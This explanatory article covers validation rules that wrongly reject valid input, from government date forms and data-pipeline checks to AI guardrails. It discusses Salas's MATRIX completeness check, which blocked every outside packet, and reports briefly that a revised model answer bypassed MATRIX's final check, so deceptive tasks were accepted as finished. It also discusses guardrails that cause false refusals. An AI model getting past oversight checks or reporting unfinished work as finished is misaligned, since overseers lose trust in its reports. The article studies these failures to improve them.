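# Safety rules that reject valid work from other teams and tools

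## What it means for a rule to reject valid work

A validity rule is a written condition that an input must meet before a person or a program will accept it. Such rules apply at most points where work passes from one party to another. A web form checks what a visitor types, a data pipeline checks the files that another team delivers, a test suite checks a programmer's code, and a filter checks what a chatbot is about to show. People write these rules to keep out bad inputs, but the rules also reject good ones, often because the input came from people or software that the rule's author did not anticipate.

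Suppose a programmer builds a form with a date field. She writes dates as 2024-09-01, tries the form with a dozen of her own dates, and makes the code reject any other format. A visitor who types "1 September 2024" gets an error, although the date is real and any clerk could read it.

Something similar happened on the British government's service for people applying to train as teachers. *Date input*, a page of the GOV.UK Design System (the government's shared library of form parts), describes a component with three boxes for day, month and year and a hint such as "27 3 2007". Hundreds of applicants typed the month as a word, in full or abbreviated, and got an error. The service's team changed the component to accept month names and reported that errors then "dropped dramatically". In August 2023 the design system's maintainers began recommending that every government service accept month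 names. Another page, *Ask users for Dates*, still calls for more research into whether this helps.

### Kinds of rule

A schema is a validity rule about form. It specifies which fields must be present and what type, format or range they must have. JSON, a plain-text format that much software uses to exchange data, has its own schema language. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft specification at the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a schema as a list of rules that determine whether any document belongs to a set, where the documents in the set are the valid ones. A schema can then never reject a valid input, because "valid" means whatever the schema accepts. The cases that follow need a different sense of the word, in which an input is valid if it serves the rule's purpose. In that sense, "1 September 2024" is a valid date even if the code rejects it.

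A contract is a validity rule that states what one party or program must supply before another will proceed. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained software contracts using the example of a Paris courier. The customer hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or unpaid. In a program, the customer's obligations become a precondition, a requirement that every call to a routine must satisfy, and Meyer treats any violation as a bug in the caller. This works well when the precondition is right, but a wrong precondition can cause valid calls to be logged as caller errors. Meyer also ruled out hidden clauses, so a customer who meets the stated terms must get the service. A form breaks this rule if it asks for a "date" but accepts only one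 unstated format.

A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and can block it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, list the usual kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that inspect each action of a model that runs code. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) notes that an external guard of this sort reduces exposure to harmful requests but requires more computation and causes additional false refusals.

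A rule's authoring context is the people, tools, examples and habits its author had in mind when writing it. Transfer means using the rule on inputs from outside that context. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) uses both terms to describe a contract that governed AI agents' office work and failed on files from outside its authoring context.

### Enforcing a rule and having the right rule

The code for the programmer's date field enforces her rule as written. It accepts four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, and rejects everything else. But the rule doesn't capture what she means by a valid date. It rejects "1 September 2024" and accepts 2024-02-31, which has the right format but doesn't exist. The rule made no mistakes on her own dozen dates, so her tests could not have revealed that it fails on dates from elsewhere.

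Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a product meets its requirements, from validation, which NASA's software handbook describes as checking whether the requirements define the right behaviours.

Better enforcement doesn't fix a wrong rule. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes agreements that software can hold AI agents to, gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The bookings can satisfy every clause and still leave the traveller with a useless trip. Formal mathematics has the same limitation, even in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer checking, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean's core certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement.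 Somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem. Salas concedes a similar limitation in his own system, which can implement a contract deterministically but cannot establish that the contract covers everything the real process needs.

A rule that works on one population of inputs can fail on another without being changed, so it needs to be checked separately on each. The JSON Schema draft forbids a validator from consulting anything besides the schema and the document, so two equal documents get the same result regardless of provenance (who or what produced them). If such a rule does worse on a partner's files than on its author's, the files must differ in a way that affects the result, such as a blank where the author's software would have written a zero.

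### How a hand-written rule overfits

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure overfitting. A model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it learns their incidental features as well as the general pattern. For example, a program trained to recognise invoices using only one supplier's invoices may learn that supplier's letterhead. It will then score perfectly on the training examples and fail on the next supplier's invoices.

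A hand-written rule can do the same, because the author's examples serve as training data. She looks at some inputs that she knows to be good, writes a condition, and adjusts it until they all meet it. Those inputs share the export settings of one spreadsheet program as well as whatever makes them valid, and both can end up in the condition. If she then tests the rule on the same inputs, it passes for the same reason that the invoice program did. The parallel is imperfect, because a human author knows plenty about dates that isn't in her examples and could have used that knowledge to write a wider rule.

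In ordinary software, rules seem to be too narrow more often than too broad. In *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs*, Wang, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to describe acceptable strings of text. They read 350 fixes adopted by Apache, Mozilla, Google and Facebook projects, and found 165 bugs in which the pattern itself behaved wrongly. The pattern rejected valid strings in 102 of these, accepted invalid ones in 36, and did both in 17. Two causes stood out. Some programmers mishandled special characters such as the backslash, so the pattern didn't express the rule they had in mind. Other bugs were failures of transfer, in which the inputs changed and nobody updated the pattern.

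However, the count covers only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. A user who cannot submit a form tends to complain, while a bad string that the rule wrongly accepts may sit unnoticed in a database for years, so the true ratio could be less lopsided.

### The two errors and how to count them

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed" to show how legal rules miss their purposes. The sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but, taken literally, does not exclude bears or pigs. Keeping out the guide dog is a false rejection of a valid input. Admitting a bear is a false acceptance of an invalid or harmful input, which writers on AI filters also call under-blocking.

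| | Rule accepts it | Rule rejects it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid input** | Correct acceptance | False rejection | Specificity: the share of valid inputs that the rule accepts |
| **Invalid input** | False acceptance | Correct rejection | Sensitivity: the share of invalid inputs that the rule rejects |

Neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough to judge a rule on its own, because a rule can score perfectly on one by rejecting or accepting everything. In JSON Schema, the schema "false" rejects every document, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. The schema "true" accepts every document, so those values are reversed.

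Amer and colleagues proved that if a language model can produce any finite string, a guardrail can score 1 on both exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it violates the policy. No such algorithm exists for idealised policies about truth, or about what a program does when it runs. Under those policies, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. This result does not set a minimum average error rate in practice, and it does not apply to the date field, since a program can easily decide whether a string names a real date.

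This example is invented. A rule checks 1,000 inputs, of which 50 (5%) are invalid and 950 are valid. Its sensitivity is 0.99, so on average it rejects 49.5 of the 50 invalid inputs. Only the specificity differs between the columns.

| Invented example | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs accepted | 931 | 665 |
| Valid inputs rejected | 19 | 285 |
| Invalid inputs rejected | 49.5 | 49.5 |
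| All rejections | 68.5 | 334.5 |
| Share of rejections that are false | about 28% | about 85% |

At a specificity of 0.70, more than five in six rejected inputs are valid work. Sensitivity is the same in both columns, so measuring it alone would not show this difference.

The share of rejections that are false also depends on how many inputs are invalid. With specificity still at 0.98, only about 2% of rejections are false if half of the 1,000 inputs are invalid, but two in three are false if 1% are invalid. This makes results from balanced test sets easy to misread. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails for medical questions on 1,100 high-risk queries and 1,000 benign ones. Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 1,085 of the high-risk queries and 74 of the benign ones, so roughly one block in sixteen was a mistake. If only 5% of queries to a real service were high-risk, about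 59% of its blocks would be mistakes at the same two rates.

Research fields use "false positive" in opposite senses. Guardrail researchers count a harmful input as a positive, so the medical study's false-positive rate is the share of benign questions that the filter blocks. Researchers who study answer checkers count a correct answer as a positive, so Gupta and Joshi call a rejected correct answer a false negative and a rewarded wrong answer a false positive. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of checking programs that language models write, follows the answer-checking convention. Under that convention, a program that fails every submission has a true-positive rate of 0, whereas a guardrail that blocked every query would have a true-positive rate of 100%. "False rejection" and "false acceptance" mean the same thing in all these fields.

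### Other reasons for a rejection

A rule may be right to reject work from outside, because the work may be defective. The date 2024-02-31, for example, is invalid no matter who typed it. To tell whether a rejection is wrong, someone has to judge validity without relying on the rule. A person who knows the purpose and has not seen the verdict can do this, or a researcher can build inputs that are certain to be valid. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used the second method to test programs that mark mathematics. Xin took known correct answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error.

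Sometimes the standard itself is ambiguous. A British reader takes 3/4/2007 as 3 April and an American takes it as March 4, so a form that rejects it has not clearly rejected a valid date. (*Ask users for Dates* advises form designers to show a sample date with a day of 13 or more and a month of 9 or less, which makes the order clear.) Xin's audit records such cases separately. For example, some marking programs expect a bare answer and were never advertised as able to extract one from the notation around it. If one of these rejects a boxed answer, Xin records an ambiguity in the specification rather than a defect. Xin admits that deciding what each program was advertised to handle was a judgement call, and published the decisions so that others could contest them.

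The strictness may also be deliberate. Organisations that train teachers send records to another British government service, Register trainee teachers, whose *trainee_start_date* specification gives the format as YYYY-MM-DD, with 2024-09-01 as an example. The programmer imposed the same format on her visitors, but here the developers of the sending software can read the requirement in advance and comply with it once. Meyer calls this style "demanding", as opposed to "tolerant", and regards the choice between them as partly a matter of taste.

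Deliberate strictness still produces false rejections. A minimum driving age of sixteen shuts out some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and Schauer points out that lawmakers know this when they set it. On his account, a rule is more than a rule of thumb only if people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. But Schauer also describes cases that nobody imagined when drafting the rule, and a defence of deliberate strictness does not cover them. Month names on the teacher-training form were such a case, because the team behind the form learned about them from the errors of hundreds of applicants.

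## A completeness check for AI agents that blocked every outside packet

In *Correct Is Not Governed*, from August 2026, Jesus Salas, a Microsoft employee who does this research in his own time, tested one of his own completeness rules for false rejections. The rule had made no errors on his own examples. He then ran it on 30 files from outside the context it was written in, and it rejected all 30, including seven that reviewers considered complete.

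### How the check works

MATRIX, Salas's prototype, supervises office work done by AI agents. An agent here is a language model that performs a task in several steps, often with software tools. The part that failed is much simpler than most of MATRIX, which records which policy a decision relied on, what evidence shows that a task is finished, and which work to redo when a policy changes.

Suppose a company asks an agent whether staff may send customer records to a supplier abroad. The agent receives a packet of policies and other documents and proposes a ruling. Before the ruling takes effect, a fixed program compares the packet with a completeness contract, which lists the classes of authority the packet must contain. Here, the contract might require the company's privacy policy and a source on the destination country's law. If the packet contains nothing on the foreign law, the program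 blocks the ruling and escalates the case, however confident the agent was.

The program uses only metadata, the recorded facts about each document, and does not interpret the text. It therefore gives the same result every time on the same packet. The agent's prompt never includes the contract, so the agent cannot tailor its answer to it.

### The test on Salas's own material

Salas used 30 public policy sources to build 12 scenarios, each with a conflict between policies to resolve. He also built two incomplete cases by removing a class of source that the contract required. The agent, Microsoft's small language model Phi-4, ruled on each incomplete case six times, once for each combination of two packet layouts and three random seeds. Phi-4 never proposed to escalate, and MATRIX blocked all 12 rulings.

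The check is useful because a little ordinary code caught, every time, a gap that the model always missed. But a program that escalated every case would also have scored 12 out of 12. Salas then wrote completeness contracts for the 12 standard scenarios and found that MATRIX made no false escalations in 120 executions (12 scenarios, two layouts, five seeds). Salas acknowledges adding this test after seeing the first result and using the same material.

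The evidence is weaker than those totals suggest. A new seed changes what Phi-4 writes but not which documents are in the packet, so a fixed program has to return the same result. The 12 blocks come from two distinct contracts, and the 120 acceptances come from 12 contracts. If 120 separate packets had all passed, a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result) would put specificity at about 97% or higher. For 12 out of 12, the lower bound is about 74%. For two incomplete cases out of two, sensitivity could be as low as 16%.

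Even these intervals are generous, because they assume the packets are a random sample of everything MATRIX might encounter. Salas wrote the scenarios and the contracts himself, and he accepts that perfect scores like these result partly from how the test was built.

Passing the check was also weak evidence of a good ruling. Phi-4 reached exactly the expected ruling in only 48 of the 120 complete executions.

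### Thirty packets from outside

For the transfer test, Salas had AI agents prepare 30 synthetic packets in separate contexts. A context is everything available to a model during a session, so an agent in a fresh one starts without the contract author's examples and habits. Two more agents in fresh contexts acted as domain reviewers and judged whether each packet was complete, and another agent in a separate context acted as adjudicator. None of these reviewers had access to the machine's contract. However, the agents shared a filesystem, and Salas describes the separation as procedural, not as a security barrier.

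The reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30 packets, or 87%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Two reviewers who each marked 22 packets as incomplete, but picked them at random, would agree on about 61% of packets. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

(0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) = 0.659

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers' kappa of 0.659 means they mostly shared a standard, but they disagreed about four packets in a set where only seven were finally judged complete.

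MATRIX blocked all 23 packets whose adjudicated label was "incomplete", so its sensitivity was 1. It also blocked all seven complete packets, so its specificity was 0. Its accuracy, the share of packets it classified correctly, was 23 out of 30, or 0.767. A program that blocked every packet without reading it would have the same accuracy, because its accuracy would equal the share of packets that were incomplete. If only one packet in twenty were incomplete, that program's accuracy would be 0.05.

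MATRIX accepted none of the seven complete packets, but seven is a small sample. The 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from 0 to about 41%, because a contract that accepted 41% of complete packets would have a 2.5% chance of rejecting seven in a row. So MATRIX might accept some outside work. Even at 41%, though, it would block about six complete packets in ten, and the whole interval lies below the 74% floor from Salas's own scenarios.

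Salas had made the rest of the experiment conditional on the contract handling both kinds of packet well. It failed on the complete packets, so he treats the later comparisons of whole workflows as diagnostic only.

### Was wording the cause?

Differences in vocabulary are an obvious possible cause. If a contract asks for a "data protection approval" and an outside packet contains a "privacy sign-off", a program that matches labels will report a missing document. Salas tried a fix he calls semantic normalization, a term that generally means converting different expressions for the same thing into one standard form before comparing them. He tested it on a separate set of 40 packets, half of which reviewers considered complete. MATRIX again blocked all 20 incomplete packets, and this time it accepted three of the 20 complete ones.

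| Test | Incomplete packets blocked | Complete packets accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy of blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas's own scenarios, counting distinct contracts | 2 of 2 | 12 of 12 | 1.000 | 0.143 |
| Outside packets | 23 of 23 | 0 of 7 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Expanded set, after normalization | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.575 | 0.500 |

Accuracy fell from 0.767 to 0.575 even though the check had, if anything, improved. It fell because the expanded set contained a larger share of complete packets, most of which MATRIX wrongly rejected. MATRIX accepted three of 20 complete packets, which is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from about 3% to 38%. That range overlaps heavily with the range for the original test, so it isn't clear that normalization helped.

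The material was also compromised, because Salas assembled the 40 packets after the original 30 had been open to inspection. He calls the exercise a "burned-corpus" diagnostic that cannot replace the first result. Seeing the earlier packets usually makes a repair look better than it is, because the person making it knows what went wrong last time, so a specificity of 15% is discouraging.

The check still blocked 17 of the 20 complete packets after normalization. If wording had been the main obstacle and the normalization had worked, most of them should have passed. Salas's totals fit two explanations. The normalization may have missed equivalents that a person would have recognised, or the contract may have required things that the reviewers considered unnecessary. For example, a reviewer might accept one memo that covers both company policy and foreign law, while the contract requires a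 separate source for each. Better translation would not fix that, because the disagreement is about what a complete packet needs.

### What a diagnosis of each block can reveal

Salas does not give a cause for each of the seven wrong blocks. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, examined every halt made by a similar system, a fixed program that checks what one AI agent hands to the next. Elina ran 522 trials in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with planted errors for the program to catch. In the runs where Maat could halt the work, it did so 94 times. Of these halts, 45 stopped the planted error, 13 stopped a real error that nobody had planted, one was a legitimate escalation, and 35 were false alarms on correct work.

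Most of the false alarms, 22 in all, occurred because a safety component had carried over its memory of failures from earlier trials and switched Maat to its strictest level. At that level, every handoff needed a record of provenance. The agents had attached one to individual fields and items, but the program checked for it only at the top level of the document. Eight more false alarms came from legitimately empty answers, such as a patient with no declared allergies. In four, Maat compared a correctly refused insurance claim with the amount due on a payable one, and in the last it treated transaction counts as tax rates. Standardising the agents' vocabulary would have fixed few of these, if any.

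The first version of Elina's article reported better results with Maat in all six workflows. But three of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early halt, so they counted false alarms as successes. When Elina rescored the false alarms as failed work, the workflows did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six domains. Elina has since repaired the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet repeated the trials live.

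A check can also reject everything because it is broken. Salas (2026) reports such an accident in *Governance Records as Supervision*, a study of whether plans that pass an automatic checker make good training data for a model. Salas used planning puzzles and a checker that others had written. During one evaluation the checker failed to load a software library, and the evaluation program recorded the crash as a rejection of the plan. Salas withdrew the evaluation and rescored the saved answers. The MATRIX transfer test shows no sign of such a fault, and the three later acceptances count against one. But a crash would also produce 30 blocks out of 30, and a reason for each block would show whether that had happened.

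Totals can also hide the opposite problem, where only one of several rules used together is good. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four fixed checks for an AI agent that handles airline bookings in a public benchmark. Each check compares a proposed change with the database and rejects it if it breaks the airline's policy. Together, the checks raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. But when Reddy and colleagues audited the blocks, they found that one check, on cancellations, was right all 161 times and accounted for almost the whole gain, while another was right in only 5% of its blocks.

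The cancellation check supports the case for fixed rules, because it made no wrong blocks on airline tasks that other people wrote. It could avoid them because the policy depends on facts in the database, such as the fare class and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. This was an easier test than Salas's, since Reddy and colleagues could read the airline's policy before writing their checks, and they chose the four checks on the same benchmark. Whether a packet of documents is complete is less clearly defined, and the metadata may not contain the answer at all.

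### How much the AI reviewers can settle

The claim that MATRIX made seven false rejections depends on the reviewers being right about those seven packets. The reviewers were AI agents, which can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong about 9% of the time.

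Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 votes for nine judges and about 1.4 for two. Salas's task was different, so the figure may not carry over, but a kappa of 0.659 between two AI reviewers is weaker support than the same kappa between two people with separate training and experience. Agents also wrote the packets, so writers and reviewers may have shared a standard for completeness that a compliance officer would reject. If so, some of MATRIX's seven blocks were correct.

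It is hard to defend the contract fully this way. The reviewers were not generally lenient, since 23 of the 30 packets ended up labelled incomplete, and the other seven labels would all have to be wrong. Salas also considers the result enough to reject any general claim that his contract recognises complete packets, even though the reviewers were not independent humans.

These results are not enough to estimate how often such a check would block valid work in a real organisation. One person designed the system, the contract and the experiment, every packet was synthetic, and Salas did not measure how much time people would spend on the escalated cases. MATRIX accepted no bad work in these tests, but in a later trial of another part of the system, it accepted two of three deliberately deceptive tasks as finished because a revised answer from the model had bypassed the final check. Salas has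 since changed the code.

### Salas's conclusion and the study he proposes

Salas writes, "Determinism makes a rule reproducible; it does not make the rule valid." He would keep fixed checks for conditions that can be decided from metadata, such as an expired policy or a missing signature where the rules require two. He would send questions that need interpretation, including whether a packet is complete in substance, to a model or a person. MATRIX's contract had used a list of document classes to decide a question that needed interpretation.

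The distinction matters more in the system Salas designed next. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes that a single service approve everything agents do that has an outside effect, such as sending a payment or a message. If the service wrongly rejects valid work, agents have no other way to carry it out. Salas acknowledges that a bad contract could cause this, and calls for independent authors, human adjudication and a monitored appeals process before anyone uses such a system in open-ended settings. The paper's tests of MATRIX still used two vendor-approval workflows he had written himself.

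He argues that adding more scenarios of his own would widen coverage without showing that the contract works elsewhere. His proposed next study starts with one real or realistic business task. People who had no part in designing MATRIX or its contract must own the policies, write the packets, define when the work is finished and review the results. They would fix the list of authorities and facts before the work starts, and the definition of "finished" before anyone sees the evidence. The study would then compare MATRIX with an agent that reviews its own work and with a system that retrieves documents and verifies its citations.

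The study would also set limits in advance for false blocks, missed work and the burden on human reviewers. For completeness contracts, Salas wants different people or organisations to write the policy, translate it into a schema, produce the packets and judge them. Anyone who changes the contract after seeing the labels would have to retest it on new packets.

A single task could expose another failure as stark as the first, but showing that the contract works would take more data. With the same interval as before, 72 complete packets would have to pass without a false block to put the lower bound on specificity above 95%.

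## Data pipeline checks that raise false alarms on good data

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, reshapes it and delivers it somewhere else, usually on a schedule. For example, a shop's website might write each day's orders to a file, which a pipeline passes overnight to the sales report and to the program that recommends products. Different teams often own the two ends, and the team that writes the file can change it without knowing who reads it, so engineers put checks in between.

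Teams have good reason to check the data in their pipelines. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident at Google in which a program that had recorded the age of web documents in days began recording it in hours. A 30-day-old document was then listed with an age of 720, and the search-ranking software kept running on the wrong numbers.

Salas wrote his completeness contracts by hand for a dozen scenarios. A single table in a large company can have hundreds of columns, so data engineers often let software propose the rules from the existing data alone.

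### A list of five countries

Deequ is Amazon's open-source tool for checking data. In the Amazon Web Services tutorial *Test data quality at scale with Deequ*, an engineer checks a table of 3,120,938 electronics reviews. She requires at least 3 million rows, star ratings from 1 to 5, no negative years, and a marketplace of "US", "UK", "DE", "JP" or "FR". Deequ calculates the share of rows that meet the marketplace condition, and the check passes only if every row does.

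Suppose Amazon adds reviews from its Canadian site, and 1,000 rows arrive marked "CA". The share of rows with a label on the list falls to 99.97% and the check fails, although the reviews are genuine and correctly labelled. At Amazon, a failed check can stop the publication of the whole dataset, so these 1,000 rows could cause other teams to lose access to 3.1 million good reviews. Data engineers call this a false alarm, since a failed check usually sends somebody a message. The same check would pass a French review mislabelled "US", because it only tests whether the label is on the list.

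Instead of typing the list herself, the engineer can have Deequ scan the table and suggest checks. For this table, it suggests the same five countries. AWS recommends reviewing the suggestions before using them in production, because Deequ generates them on the assumption that the scanned data is correct. But the list would omit Canada even if all the scanned data were correct.

Sometimes a check should accept only values it has already seen. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes a fictitious program that predicts clicks on film trailers and stops if a film's genre was absent from its training data. Its predictions for an unfamiliar genre might be worthless, so stopping can be reasonable even when the genre is real.

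### Why a good summary makes a bad rule

*Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) gives the example of a date column that so far runs from "Mar 01 2019" to "Mar 30 2019". TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), Google's counterpart to Deequ, proposed a fixed list of the dates it had seen. Potter's Wheel, an older program for summarising columns, would produce the pattern "Mar", two digits, "2019". Song and He wanted a wider pattern of three letters, two digits and four digits, which would also accept dates from other months and years.

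| Rule | "Mar 31 2019" | "Apr 01 2019" | "Apr 99 2019" |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the 30 dates seen | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Mar", two digits, "2019" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Three letters, two digits, four digits | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The list fails the next day. The pattern with "Mar" works one day longer, then rejects every new date. Only the general pattern still works in April, but it also accepts a date that doesn't exist.

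As a summary, though, the "Mar" pattern is the best of the three. Someone opening an unfamiliar file can learn from it that the file covers March 2019, and would learn much less from "three letters and some digits". But the same close fit makes it an overfitted rule. The month, the year and the three-letter format are all constant in this column, so the column alone doesn't show which of them will last. Anyone who knows the calendar can tell, but many of the columns that Song and He studied held internal codes, such as the delivery status of an online advertisement. For those, even a person may have to look at similar columns elsewhere.

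### Choosing a pattern with evidence from other columns

Song and He automated that search. They collected about 7 million columns from the system that stores data for Microsoft products such as Bing and Office, and used them to estimate how often each possible pattern would raise a false alarm.

The program first generates candidate patterns for a column. In a column of times such as "9/12/2019 9:07:45 AM", a pattern can match the first "9" as that exact character, one digit, any run of digits, any number, and so on, with seven options in all. Combining the options for every part of the value gives about 3.3 billion patterns. The program considers only those that match every value in the column, and excludes the one that matches any text.

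Next it tests the candidates on the other columns. For each candidate, it finds every column in which at least one value matches, and calculates the share of values in that column that don't. Song and He call this share the column's impurity. One of their examples is a column of 12 times between 9:12 in the morning and 12:21 in the afternoon:

- A pattern that requires "AM" fails on the two afternoon times, so the impurity is 2/12.
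- A pattern that allows only one digit for the hour fails on eight times, so the impurity is 8/12.
- A pattern that allows any number of digits for the hour and any two letters at the end matches everything, so the impurity is 0/12.

The reasoning is that one program usually writes a whole column, so its values should all be valid and of the same kind. If a pattern matches only some of them, it is probably too narrow, and the impurity estimates how often it would reject valid values. The estimated false-alarm rate is the average impurity over all the matching columns. If 4,800 columns have an impurity of 0 and 200 have an impurity of 1%, the estimate is 0.04%.

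Finally the program chooses. Write h for a candidate pattern, FPR(h) for its estimated false-alarm rate and Cov(h) for the number of columns with a matching value. The problem is then:

minimise FPR(h), subject to FPR(h) ≤ r and Cov(h) ≥ m

The user sets r, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and m, the minimum number of matching columns required as evidence. With r at 0.1% and m at 100, the two narrow patterns fail, and the wide one qualifies with a rate of 0.04% and 5,000 matching columns. The same procedure would reject the pattern of "Mar", two digits, and "2019" if enough other date columns mix March 2019 dates with dates from other months.

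Song and He prove that if n columns contain random samples of all valid values, the chance of choosing a pattern that is too narrow is at most (1/2)ⁿ. But files from one company are not random samples, and they may all share a date format that none of its partners use. In that case, the chosen pattern would still reject a valid date such as "1 April 2019". Basing the rule on a whole company's data instead of one column is a big improvement, but the method uses no evidence from outside the company.

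The formula also doesn't account for how well a pattern catches errors, so it could select a very loose one. Song and He tried choosing the pattern that matched the fewest columns instead, but found it worked less well in practice.

Real columns also contain unusual values, such as a special marker for missing data. An extended version of the method tolerates a few of these and raises an alarm only if a statistical test detects a change in their share. In Song and He's example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% should pass and a rise to 5% should not. But even the smaller rise can trigger an alarm if the column is long enough. It adds one unusual value to a column of 9,000, about the average length in Microsoft's data, but about 300 to a column as long as Amazon's review table, where a standard test at the 1% level would raise the alarm.

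### How often the suggested rules were wrong

Song and He tested the tools' suggested rules on Microsoft's production data. TFDV's rules raised false alarms on over 90% of text columns, and Deequ's on over 20%. In these figures, a column with one wrongly rejected value could count the same as a column with thousands. The findings are several years old. Song and He first tested a version of TFDV from early 2020, and in March 2021 they confirmed that the latest version still handled the March dates the same way.

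Song and He used TFDV's suggested schemas without human review, although Google's TensorFlow guide to the tool strongly advises developers to review and refine them. The guide says that the tool infers schemas conservatively to avoid overfitting, and another page of TensorFlow's documentation calls the inferred schema "best-effort". The guide also shows how to fix a false alarm. If an unexpected payment type called "Prcard" turns out to be legitimate, a developer can add it to the list of accepted values with one line of code. The 90% figure therefore measures TFDV's unedited suggestions and is weak evidence about the results of teams that edited them carefully.

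Editing takes time and skill, though. Song and He asked five programmers, each with at least five years' experience, to write patterns for 20 columns. Two failed completely because their patterns were malformed or didn't match the examples. The other three averaged almost two minutes per column and a precision of 0.47, which on Song and He's measure means that more than half of their patterns raised a false alarm on later data. An engineer who works with a column every day might well do better.

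Song and He's own method did much better. They gave it the first tenth of each column and tested the resulting rule on the rest. On the 571 of the 1,000 columns for which a useful pattern was possible, it avoided false alarms 96% of the time. They also tested each rule on data swapped in from other columns, and it detected 88% of these swaps on average. Every method did worse on health files from the British government, many of them edited by hand.

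Tu, He and colleagues later found almost the opposite fault in Deequ and TFDV. They set the tools to compare statistics for whole columns, such as how far the mix of values had shifted since the last delivery. With these fixed settings, the tools raised few false alarms but missed many errors. Either tool can be too strict or too lax, depending on which checks an engineer turns on.

### Alerts that engineers stopped reading

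*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Meta responded to a check that raised many false alarms. Meta regularly retrains its machine-learning models on fresh data, which can have tens of thousands of columns. The company encouraged engineers to set an alert on each column's completeness, the share of its values that are not blank. If completeness dropped by more than 30%, the alert notified the on-call engineer.

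Too many of the notifications were false alarms, so the engineers silenced them, a response people in the field call alert fatigue. Some reduced the false alarms by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work and they eventually stopped. False rejections can therefore lead to false acceptances, because nobody acts on a silenced alert even when it is right.

Part of the problem is the large number of columns. If each of 10,000 columns had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a given day, the engineer on call would get about ten a day. Real but harmless changes also triggered many alerts. A model's predictions usually stay about as accurate when an unimportant column goes blank. Some measures jump on Black Friday or differ between weekdays and weekends even when nothing is wrong. For this reason, Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted only if a model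 retrained on it performs worse.

Meta couldn't block all suspicious data, because the models in use would then go stale. Shankar and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with GATE, which compares each day's statistics with those of many earlier days. It also groups columns that tend to move together, so that one underlying fault is less likely to set off hundreds of alerts. On data from Instagram, GATE's precision (the share of alerts that were right) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

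Tu and colleagues also learn limits from past deliveries, but they start by capping the false-alarm rate. Suppose that on average 90% of a column's values are filled in, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance that this percentage lands at least β from its average is at most (σ/β)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the rule accepts anything from 85% to 95%, its false-alarm rate is at most (0.01/0.05)², or 4%. Widening the limits to 80% and 100% reduces this maximum to 1%.

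The program builds many such limits on different statistics. It then damages copies of the column in 60 ways, such as blanking out values or changing units, and records which limits catch which damage. From these results, it chooses a set of limits to catch as much of the damage as possible while keeping the sum of their false-alarm rates under the cap. On 2,000 columns from Microsoft pipelines, it outperformed more than 20 other methods.

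The cap holds only if new data resembles the old. Tu and colleagues give the example of a table with one row for each of the 50 US states, from which the program can learn that the "state" column always has exactly 50 distinct values. That rule would catch many faults, but it would also reject the table when somebody correctly added Puerto Rico, the same failure as with Amazon's sixth country.

### Rules written by language models

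Language models offer another source of evidence because they can read the program that will use the data. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives an invented example of why this might help. A travel company buys a startup, and the company's engineers let Deequ suggest checks from a sample of the startup's bookings. One night the checks reject a delivery because it contains the location "GER" and the guest category 3. The startup's staff explain that an old booking system sometimes writes "GER", that category 3 is rare but valid, and that their programs can handle both.

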